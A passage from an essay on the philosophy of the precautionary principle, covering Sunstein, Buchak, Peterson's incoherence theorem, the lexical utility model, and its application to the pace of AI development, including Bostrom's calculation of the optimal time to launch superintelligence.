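Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food, workplaces and air pollution see the same hazards repeatedly, so they can estimate probabilities from records. For a pandemic or climate change, regulators may be able to give a range, such as a 2 to 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Break-even analysis will then often settle whether to regulate. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even without knowing where in that range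 they fall. If a new technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million, a ban would be a mistake.

Break-even analysis fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap widely. Sunstein describes a technology whose costs might be anything from nothing to $900 billion, or even human extinction, and whose benefits have a similar range. He accepts that such cases are exotic but says we are living with some of them, such as new technologies and the early stage of a pandemic. He therefore grants that Gardiner's argument applies to few decisions, but insists that those few matter.

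### Giving bad outcomes more weight

If decision-makers usually have rough probabilities, they need a cautious rule that uses them. Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes one between expected value and maximin. It starts with the value of an option's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. In an expected-value calculation, the weight is the chance itself, *p*. For a cautious person it is smaller, for example *p*², so a one in ten chance of an improvement counts as one in a hundred.

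Buchak's example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. The chance of success is 10 percent in music and 99 percent in law, so expected value slightly favours music, by 1 to 0.99. With the cautious weights, music drops to 0.1 and law only to 0.98. A musical career would have to be worth about 98 times a legal one before this person chose it.

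Her method makes the first table in this section much easier to understand. Expected value favours Alternative 2 if the chance of Scenario 1 is above one in nine. With the cautious weights, the chance has to be above one in three. Maximin rules out Alternative 2 at any probability. Caution therefore comes in degrees, and a large enough benefit can still justify a gamble.

Buchak argues that when we make decisions for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Climate policy affects future people whom nobody can consult, so governments should accept high costs now to reduce even a fairly small chance of disaster. The assumption of caution makes sense when the people we expose to a danger would get little from it. It is harder to apply when the precaution would harm those same people, as when patients who need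 an untested drug have to go without it.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two motives for this kind of caution: ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, and risk avoidance, which gives more weight to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are exact. It argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, Gardiner's first condition, that probabilities are missing, is less important than it looks, because a government that knew the exact chance of a catastrophe would still have reason to spend more than the expected loss on preventing it.

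### What is the worst case, and what does avoiding it cost?

When regulators have no probabilities, Sunstein thinks the choice should depend largely on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what we lose by choosing maximin. Even then, regulators can often estimate both roughly.

Sunstein compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That is bad advice if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor annoyance and the step from 10 to 15 is a great improvement, but much better advice if people die at −6 and not at −5. Similarly, maximin would ban a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, although most governments could easily absorb that loss. Sunstein says that when the downsides are roughly equal and one upside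 is far larger, it may be better to follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

This test is a crude cost–benefit analysis of maximin itself. It needs more information than maximin does, because a regulator must know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. Sometimes nobody knows this. Sunstein, for example, mentions the difficulty of comparing the losses from a catastrophic pandemic with the losses from enormous spending to control it. The test works best when one worst case is far worse than the other and the safer option gives up little, which is much the same situation that Gardiner's conditions describe.

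In experiments on fairness, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people to choose a principle for distributing income. Most preferred the highest average income, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum, to either the highest average alone or Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off. Sunstein thinks that sensible people would treat precautions in the same way, avoiding outcomes below some floor and otherwise seeking the greatest benefit. The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because dividing income is a different problem from preventing a disaster, and they don't show where the floor should be.

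Sunstein also warns about the cumulative cost of precautions. Suppose a society faces 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 1,000 lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. It can remove any single hazard at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will spend its money on the possible catastrophes first, perhaps until nothing is left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur. Each precaution might look justified by itself, but the society would still end up poor and badly protected.

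Even so, he ends by accepting quite a lot of precaution. He writes that no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases and people must use judgement. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where there is a genuine chance of catastrophe, its probability is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn more. He names pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence as possible examples. If we end up taking too many precautions, his answer is "well, so be it". A society can take that attitude towards a few dangers but not a thousand, so it has to choose them carefully.

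## Can a precautionary rule be made logically consistent?

Sunstein's paralysis objection applies only when a precaution carries serious risks of its own. Some decision theorists argue that a precautionary rule conflicts with other rules any rational person should follow, an objection that would hold even if every precaution were harmless. The two objections are easy to confuse because Sunstein also calls the strongest forms of the principle "incoherent" in *Precautions & nature*. Steel's consistency test, which prevents a version of the principle from ruling out the precaution it recommends, answers Sunstein's objection but not the decision theorists'.

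The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. His claim, which he supported with two theorems, concerns the principle as a decision rule, meaning a rule that picks one option from several.

### Peterson's theorem

Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal. "Fatal" is only a label for outcomes bad enough to trigger the principle, and the boundary can be vague. The more powerful of his theorems says that four conditions cannot all be true. In plain words, they are:

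1. Precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other. This applies only when the chances are not negligible.
2. Trade-offs: if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
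3. Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, nobody should prefer the other.
4. Order: a decision-maker can rank any two options, and the ranking is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Peterson thought his precaution condition was so weak that every defender of the principle would have to accept it. The contradiction comes from combining this condition with the trade-off condition. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the trade-off condition with two gambles.

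| | Gain 10 | Gain 5 | Lose 5 | Lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

The best and worst outcomes are both less likely in the modified gamble. Both gambles have an expected value of zero, so they are equally good. Now suppose that losing 10 is fatal, and that 25 percent counts as sufficiently more likely than 15 percent. Under the precaution condition, the modified gamble is then better than the original, which contradicts the conclusion that they are equally good.

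Peterson's other theorem concerns a cruder rule that ranks policies only by their total chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose one policy has a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people and a 5 percent chance of killing a million, and another has these chances reversed. The total is 15 percent for both, so the rule ranks them equally, although the first is obviously better. A defender can easily avoid this theorem by distinguishing between worse and milder catastrophes.

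### Which condition should a defender reject?

Boyer-Kassem rejects the trade-off condition. Peterson himself says the principle rests on the belief that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if taking the risk could bring an enormous benefit. Anyone who believes this already denies that ordinary gains can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem also thinks the condition wrongly assumes that we can compare all outcomes on one scale, so that an economic gain in one place could balance deaths in another.

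Peterson defended his theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017). Boyer-Kassem replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that a supporter of the principle is only "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to." In his view, the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis, and the choice between them depends on how one values different outcomes.

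This is a good reply for anyone who refuses all such trades, but many defenders of the principle accept some. Steel notes that they often dismiss absolutist readings of it as unfair distortions. If they think a large enough benefit could justify a slightly higher chance of catastrophe, they accept some version of the trade-off condition and still face the contradiction.

Steel's own objection is to the word "exactly". The principle is often meant for cases where we know only that the evidence for a catastrophe is "strong" or "minimal", and that other outcomes are "good" or "poor". With categories this rough, nobody can say what increase in the chance of catastrophe would exactly balance a better chance of an excellent result.

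Boyer-Kassem's two remaining objections concern how Peterson sets up the problem. First, the conditions require a list of possible outcomes, which governments lacked when they approved CFCs. Second, Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the single most likely way each option could be fatal. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose one repair method kills the team in any of four situations, each 10 percent likely, while another kills them in one situation that is 20 percent likely. Under Peterson's condition, the team would compare 10 percent with 20 percent and choose the first method, even though it is twice as likely to kill them.

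The repair example shows that Peterson stated his condition badly, but the theorem can still hold. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, H. Orri Stefánsson (2018) suggests applying the condition only where each option has one possible fatal outcome. A general rule that gives unacceptable advice in these simple cases is wrong, however well it handles complicated ones.

Boyer-Kassem also doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes that people can't compare, but Rush Stewart does so in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025). Stewart drops both the dominance condition and the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. He shows that a version of the precaution condition still contradicts the assumption that there is at least one pair of options where the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is an acceptable choice.

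Stewart's proof shows that a defender can't avoid its conclusion by saying that lives and money are impossible to compare. But it does little to persuade someone who rejects trade-offs, since his second assumption is that the precaution condition has an exception. The question for defenders is whether they believe any such exception exists.

### Small risks that add up

Stefánsson shows why defenders who accept some trades will find it difficult to keep them small. His version of the trade-off condition, Weak Archimedes, doesn't require the exact balance that Steel objected to. It requires only that some non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be fully offset, or more than offset, by a better chance of ordinary goods. As an example, he says that most people support artificial intelligence research despite warnings of catastrophe, because it might reduce traffic deaths and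 improve medical diagnosis. The popularity of a trade doesn't prove that it is wise, but it would be extreme to claim that no trade of this kind could ever be wise.

A precautionary rule that accepts small increases in catastrophic risk for large economic gains can contradict itself. Suppose a regulator ignores differences of less than one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe. Policy 0 carries a 2 percent chance. Policies 1 to 4 each add a quarter of a point to the chance under the previous policy, along with a large economic gain. The regulator should prefer each policy to the one before it, because the added risk is small enough to ignore and the economic gain decides the choice. If preferences are transitive, the regulator should also prefer Policy 4 to Policy 0. But Policy 4 carries a 3 percent chance, one point more than Policy 0, so the precautionary rule requires the regulator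 to prefer Policy 0.

The regulator now prefers each policy to the one before it and the first policy to the last. Decision theorists usually consider this irrational. Someone with such preferences would pay a little for each change and end up with the original policy and less money.

The regulator could instead set a fixed limit, accepting any option with at most a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and avoiding the rest. This rule is transitive, but it can give different answers for single choices and sets of choices. Suppose twenty farm chemicals each bring a large benefit and have an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The regulator would approve any one of them but forbid the full set, because the chance that at least one causes the catastrophe is about 2 percent. This happens even though the chemicals don't make each other more dangerous.

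Stefánsson points out that a regulator following this rule couldn't safely judge each chemical when its maker applied, and would have to consider every chemical anyone might ever want to sell. The regulator could set a total limit on catastrophic risk and count each approval against it, but then a chemical's approval would depend on how early its maker applied, which has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. This problem seems less serious than the circular preferences, because other decision rules also have trouble with small harms that add up, as Stefánsson later acknowledged, and a regulator who knows about the problem can plan for it.

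One way to avoid these results is to stop treating the principle as a rule for choosing between policies. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson thinks it can survive as a rule about what to believe when the science is uncertain. Policymakers would then prefer false positives to false negatives and consider the views of all experts. Katie Steele (not the Daniel Steel discussed above) argues in *The precautionary principle* (2006) that it should guide how people set up a decision, for example by requiring them to include all the possible outcomes. Both proposals avoid the contradictions, but a government that followed them would still need another rule for choosing a policy.

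### The lexical model

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches took the opposite approach in 2021 and rejected the trade-off condition. They proposed a rule that always puts avoiding catastrophe first and uses ordinary gains only to break ties. This ranking is called lexical utility because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

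The model scores each outcome twice. The score *u*1 is −1 if the outcome lies beyond the harm threshold, the line above which it counts as a catastrophe, and 0 otherwise. The score *u*2 measures ordinary costs and benefits. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a situation *s* when we choose option *A*, the expected scores are

EU1(*A*) = the sum over all situations of *p*(*s*) × *u*1(*A* in *s*)

EU2(*A*) = the sum over all situations of *p*(*s*) × *u*2(*A* in *s*)

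Since *u*1 is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, EU1 is minus the probability of catastrophe. We should choose *B* over *A* if *B* has a higher EU1, or if their EU1 scores are equal and *B* has a higher EU2.

Suppose a government must decide whether a chemical plant may keep its old storage tank or must buy a safer one. A leak would kill thousands of people, which counts as a catastrophe.

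| | Chance of a leak | *u*2 without a leak | *u*2 with a leak | EU1 | EU2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old tank | 2% | 100 | 50 | −0.02 | 99 |
| Require the new tank | 1% | 60 | 10 | −0.01 | 59.5 |

The rule selects the new tank because −0.01 is higher than −0.02, and would still do so if the old tank's ordinary benefits were a million times larger. If engineers reduced the old tank's risk to exactly 1 percent, the two tanks would tie on EU1 and the government should keep the old tank, which would then have an EU2 of 99.5.

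This rule avoids Peterson's contradiction because it always ranks options by the same two numbers, which makes its rankings transitive. It satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, the axiom that no outcome is so bad that we should refuse every gamble that might lead to it. It also avoids Sunstein's paralysis, because it permits the new tank even though the tank might leak. Unlike maximin, it depends on the probability of catastrophe under each option, so we can use it to choose between options even when all of them could end in catastrophe, as may happen when delay is itself dangerous.

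### One more patient

In a later article, *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) argues that this consistency has a serious drawback. He imagines a government deciding early in the Covid-19 pandemic whether to impose a lockdown. The government counts 10,000 additional intensive-care patients as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth that. Then a fringe expert says that the number will be 10,000. Everyone considers him the least trustworthy of the experts, but there is some chance that he is right. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain, however large, could now justify staying open.

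One more patient can't matter that much to a whole society. A defender might reply that hospitals can treat only 9,999 patients, so the next one would force doctors to decide who goes without care. Stefánsson answers that only one patient would miss out, so the average risk for the 10,000 patients would be one in 10,000. This is a tragedy for that patient, but it can't justify refusing every possible benefit to everyone else.

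Real forecasts are never as exact as the one in this example, but that probably doesn't help the lexical model. With an uncertain forecast, there is probably some chance of 10,000 patients from the start. The government would then have to impose a lockdown, whatever its downsides, so long as this made the catastrophe even slightly less likely and didn't risk a different one.

Making the threshold vague, so that no single patient turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, still produces the kind of circular preferences that the rule's inventors wanted to avoid. Suppose 5,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe and 15,000 clearly is. Imagine a series of policies between these two numbers, each allowing one more patient than the last and bringing a larger economic gain. If one patient never makes the difference, there is always some gain large enough to make the next policy better, so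 the government would move step by step from 5,000 patients to 15,000. But the lexical rule says that no gain can justify 15,000 patients when 5,000 is possible, so the government should also prefer the first policy to the last.

A defender could say that somewhere in the middle it is unclear whether the next policy is better. We would then need to know what the government may do. If it may choose either policy, it may still go round the circle. If it may choose neither, it has no permitted option, which is the paralysis that Sunstein complained about. Saying that it is also unclear what the government may do only raises the same question.

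Under Stefánsson's trilemma, the lexical rule must therefore either give enormous importance to a tiny difference, permit circular choices or sometimes forbid every option. The first is probably the least bad, since laws often draw sharp, arbitrary lines and people can at least follow them. But unlike a speed limit, a lexical threshold could require a country to give up any amount of wealth to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

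### Why extinction is different

The lockdown example depends on a harm that comes in degrees. Human extinction does not come in degrees, because everyone dying differs in kind from almost everyone dying. The collapse of an ecosystem or a tipping point in the climate may be similar. When a catastrophe is binary, the threshold isn't arbitrary, and no long series of slightly worse outcomes leads up to it. Stefánsson therefore accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that extinction may belong in a category of its own. Someone could still object that extinction matters because of how many people would never live, which is a matter of degree.

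Even so, the probability of extinction comes in degrees. Before the physics laboratory CERN first ran its particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed attempts to stop the experiment. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right, but also that nobody could be certain the critics were wrong. If running the collider made extinction even slightly more likely, the lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon it, however much physicists might have learned from it.

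Many regulators ignore risks they consider small enough, which lawyers call *de minimis* risks. Adding this exception to the lexical rule would allow the collider, but it would create a new threshold. The rule would ignore a risk just below the line, while a risk just above it would outweigh every possible benefit. If the line is vague, a series of tiny increases could again lead a government to accept a risk that it should clearly refuse.

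Stefánsson finds this problem less troubling than the lockdown one, and suspects that the model's supporters would accept that any extra chance of extinction outweighs everything else. That would commit them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. It would also make the collider decision depend on very speculative guesses. Physics research might one day help people survive some other danger, so abandoning the collider might have made extinction slightly more likely too. The lexical rule would require CERN to decide which of these two tiny risks was larger and ignore almost everything it knew.

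### The practical defence

Bartha and DesRoches argue that officials sometimes have to act on information too poor for an ordinary calculation, and that within the realistic range of benefits and probabilities, no available gain may be large enough to justify the extra risk. They therefore don't need to claim that catastrophe is literally worse than any amount of ordinary loss. Steel and Bartha wrote in 2023 that the model may be a "sufficiently good approximation" that works better in practice than one that demands precise probabilities.

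The storage tank shows when this is true. The old tank has an ordinary advantage of 39.5, but its chance of a leak is one percentage point higher. An expected-value calculation would favour the new tank if a leak were more than 3,950 units worse than its ordinary costs (39.5 ÷ 0.01). If officials are sure that thousands of deaths are worse than that, they can follow the lexical rule without working out how much worse. But if the old tank's chance of leaking were only one in 100 million higher, its advantage would be about 40, and a leak would have to be about 4 billion units worse before the calculation favoured the new tank. The lexical rule is therefore a good shortcut unless the options have almost the same chance of catastrophe.

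Stefánsson largely agrees. He admits that his examples depend on unrealistically exact forecasts, and that officials who use the lexical model may often do better than those who attempt a calculation they can't carry out. He wants them to use the model with extra caution in cases like his.

Rush Stewart suggests reversing the order, with trade-offs first and precaution second. His rule applies when officials have a range of reasonable probability estimates. They first discard any option that isn't best on at least one of those estimates. From the rest, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across the estimates is highest.

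Suppose a new pesticide would bring a benefit of 100 but has a 0.1 to 5 percent chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 5,000. Restricting its use would reduce the benefit to 60 and the chance of disaster to a tenth of its original value.

| | Expected value if the chance is 0.1% | Expected value if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 95 | −150 |
| Restrict | 59.5 | 35 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

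The lexical rule would ban the pesticide, because only a ban removes the chance of disaster. Under Stewart's rule, the government would discard the ban, which isn't best on any estimate in the range, and then restrict the pesticide because 35 is better than −150. Restricting it seems the most sensible choice in the example.

When there is only one estimate, Stewart's rule becomes an ordinary expected-value calculation, which is a drawback for people who, like Buchak, think caution is reasonable even when we know the probabilities. The rule also depends on whose estimates count as reasonable. If one expert put the chance of disaster at 13 percent and officials accepted that figure as reasonable, the expected value of restricting the pesticide would be −5 by his estimate, and the rule would recommend a ban. A single expert could therefore still change the decision, but he would have to convince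 officials that his figure was reasonable, whereas under the lexical rule he would only have to persuade them that he might be right.

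## What if delay could be catastrophic too?

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson raised an objection that applies to a rule that gives weight to any expert who might be right. Manson divided every version of the principle into the same three parts that Steel later used. In one version, which he called the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility that an activity could cause a catastrophe is enough to require precautions against it.

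Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare Manson's objection to a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal thought the mere possibility of eternal suffering was reason enough to become a Christian. Critics reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to avoid punishment. Similarly, any precaution might cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government bans an engineered crop because it might destroy ecosystems. The ban might cause a famine, which might lead to nuclear war, so the catastrophe principle forbids the ban as well as the crop. Limiting the principle to precautions that couldn't themselves be catastrophic wouldn't help, because by this standard every precaution could be.

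Sunstein's paralysis argument relied on side effects that someone could investigate, such as coal smoke. Manson's objection needs only a possible story, so it applies even to precautions with no known side effects. It defeats the catastrophe principle completely but has little force against a version that requires some evidence, unless the evidence for both catastrophes is about equally good.

### Credible threats

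Turner and Hartzell consider such a version, in which a threat counts only if there is some preliminary evidence that the activity would cause the harm and some reason to think the harm would be great. This would exclude the scenario in which a crop ban leads to nuclear war. But they point out that the principle must then specify how much evidence is enough, and a strict standard has the same problem as the evidence thresholds proposed in reply to Sunstein. They found no wording that was both precise and plausible, and they suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague.

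That conclusion seems too pessimistic. Courts decide every day whether evidence is sufficient without measuring it exactly, and a regulator can do the same. Turner and Hartzell's point about remedies is harder to answer. The less officials know about how a harm would occur, the less they can know about which precaution would prevent it.

Sometimes only one side of a decision could be catastrophic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon, who compares two mistakes about climate change. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions they turn out not to need. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the planet becomes almost uninhabitable. Wasting money is bad, but people can recover from it. If McKinnon is right about the two worst cases, Manson's objection doesn't apply.

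In other cases there are credible catastrophes on both sides. Because climate change could be catastrophic, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks which choice about new energy technologies is really the precautionary one. It also asks whether anyone can credibly claim that the technology would make a real difference to the climate. The same test should apply to anyone who says that delaying a technology would be a disaster.

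### Several catastrophes at once

In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Steel and Bartha extended the lexical model to cases with more than one possible catastrophe. They were answering critics who said the principle can't explain how to divide resources among several dangers, and they proved which division is best under different assumptions.

The best way to divide safety programmes between two dangers depends on how likely each danger is. Suppose a country faces two independent dangers, each with an 8 percent chance of happening, and can afford two safety programmes, each of which halves the danger it is used on. Using both on the same danger leaves a 9.8 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, while using one on each leaves 7.8 percent. But if the chances were 16 percent and 1 percent, the country should use both programmes on the larger danger, which would leave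 about 5 percent, compared with 8.5 percent if it used one on each.

The choice also depends on whether a catastrophe is terminal, meaning that it leaves nobody alive. Suppose one danger has a 50 percent chance of happening and the other 10 percent, and the country can cut either the first to 45 percent or the second to 4 percent. If people could survive both catastrophes and wanted to suffer as few as possible, they should choose the second option, because it removes six percentage points instead of five. If both catastrophes would be terminal, they should choose the first, which gives them a 49.5 percent chance of escaping both, compared with 48 percent. Cutting the smaller danger is worth less in that case because half the time the larger one would kill everyone anyway.

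Steel and Bartha also argue that their model can recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns. This is surprising, since the model never lets ordinary gains outweigh a higher chance of catastrophe. Their claim makes more sense over the long run, because a country that neglected its schools and economy would eventually have fewer scientists and less money for preventing disasters. On that reasoning, however, whenever schooling and safety conflicted, schools would matter only for their contribution to safety, which is hard to accept.

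### The case for slowing AI development

The dispute over the pace of AI development tests these ideas because both sides warn of enormous losses. Those who want to slow down fear that companies will build a system they cannot control and that it will kill everyone. Their opponents fear that delay will lead to deaths that a more advanced system could have prevented.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which they think requires states to protect people from threats. In their view, states must therefore act even though scientists disagree about the probability of extinction. The three scholars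 found that existing laws did not meet this duty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a way to shut certain systems down safely but does not directly address extinction.

Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content, so their conclusion is a proposal about what the law requires. Their evidence of danger is mostly expert opinion. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is enough to make the threat credible. But they also rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is too weak a basis because the risk that a pause would cause a catastrophe is not zero either, so Manson's objection would apply. Even if the duty exists, a state might be able to meet it through compulsory safety tests, without slowing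 development much.

Some people who build these systems also want to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. The broadcaster NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month, warning that AI could kill all humans.

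These people know the technology well, but they are giving their judgement, not measurements. A leading company might also benefit from a slower race, though that suspicion applies less to Coxon, who left before his shares vested. The proposal for evaluators is the easiest to defend, because it would produce information about whether going faster is safe.

### Bostrom's calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. Bostrom, who proposed the maxipok rule, became known for warning about human extinction, including from AI. He doesn't define superintelligence precisely, but he roughly means AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive today will eventually die.

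He considers only people who are already alive, and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

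(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average, giving 60 in total, the limit would be 33 percent.

The next step is to let people wait while researchers make the launch safer. Expected remaining life then has two parts. One is the years people live before the launch, and the other is the 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of being alive at the launch and the chance that it succeeds. The best wait is

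*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*0 × (*m*0 + *r*) / (*m*0 − *m*1)]

where *p*0 is the chance of failure if the launch happens now, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*0 is today's death rate (1/40) and *m*1 is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). "ln" is the natural logarithm. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results.

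| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

People should keep waiting as long as another year of research reduces the launch's risk by more than their chance of dying from something else during that year. Suppose launching now has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research removes 1 percent of that risk each year. A year's wait lowers the risk to 49.5 percent, but each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Waiting is then worse for them than launching, despite the high risk.

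Bostrom argues that people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they gain less from their thousandth year than from their fiftieth. They should usually launch sooner if life after the launch would be much better than it is now. He also expects research to speed up once the advanced system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely. The pause should be longer if tests give warning signs.

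Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and more dangerous. A temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks a leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions would cause fewer of these problems than a government moratorium, but that company may be only months ahead of its competitors. He gives no probabilities for these failures, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully but not yet a measured case against one.

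### How far does the calculation go?

The model's death rate is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but most deaths come late in life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. A delay of a few years would therefore mean perhaps a third as many deaths as the model assumes, and the best delay would be longer than the model's.

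The results also depend on ignoring future generations. Suppose a government cares only about whether humanity survives, and a successful launch would remove dangers other than AI that carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's model. If the other dangers carried a 1 percent chance each year, the best wait would be about 17 years. Delay can therefore be dangerous even if only survival matters, but the other dangers have to be large to justify hurrying.

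Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. He leaves that perspective for future work in his later analysis, which he says does not by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that policymakers may still treat the analysis as a recommendation. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he gives no survey evidence. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence.

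Bostrom's calculation omits consent, which is a serious gap because a bet that is good on average may still be wrong to make on other people's behalf. But a vote would not settle the matter fairly. As Bostrom points out, old and sick people have much more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait. A majority could therefore vote for a delay that deprives a dying minority of its only chance.

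Defenders of precaution also have to decide whether ordinary deaths can amount to a catastrophe. If they can't, then under the lexical rule 62 million deaths a year are an ordinary harm, and no number of them could justify a slightly higher chance of extinction. That is difficult to defend when smaller disasters count as catastrophes. But the deaths count against delay only if superintelligence would have prevented them. That claim is at least as speculative as the claim that it would kill everyone, so someone who dismisses the danger as science fiction can't consistently rely on the 1,400 years.

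### Can precaution and innovation be reconciled?

Industry developed the innovation principle in response to the precautionary principle. In 2013, a European business group proposed that EU institutions should fully assess and address how their regulations affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because under both, regulators should consider the consequences of being wrong. The strong forms conflict because each protects something its supporters refuse to trade for anything else.

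Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking an innovation with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, blocking a safe system would cost society 20, and allowing a dangerous one would cost 1,000. The expected cost is then 18 for wrongly blocking it and 100 for wrongly allowing it, a ratio of 0.18. In Kaivanto's model, regulators should block the innovation (a red light) if the ratio is low enough, allow it (green) if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor (amber) if it falls in between.

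The size of the amber range depends on how well scientists can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If they can't tell at all, there is no amber range, and any ratio below one means red. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why people who distrust science become polarised. Since they expect to learn nothing from waiting, each group goes straight to red or green according to its own view of the possible losses.

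One form of amber light is a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. This suits an AI system with a narrow purpose, such as approving loans. Kaivanto argues in his revised abstract that it does not suit foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products, because nobody can credibly identify the costs of misjudging something with so many uses. His compromise therefore works least well for these models, which cause the most alarm.

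### Slowing development and slowing orders

These arguments are about how soon a more capable system should exist. A rule that makes an existing AI system wait before carrying out an order is a different precaution. A pause in development may last years and postpones all the benefits of the future system for everyone, while a hold on an order postpones one action and may last seconds or a day. For example, a bank could make its AI wait an hour before sending a large payment without slowing any research into new medicines.

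Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is therefore not an objection to the bank's rule. The harm from the hour's delay depends on the order. It may be close to nothing for most payments, but many people could die if the order is to warn a town about a flood.

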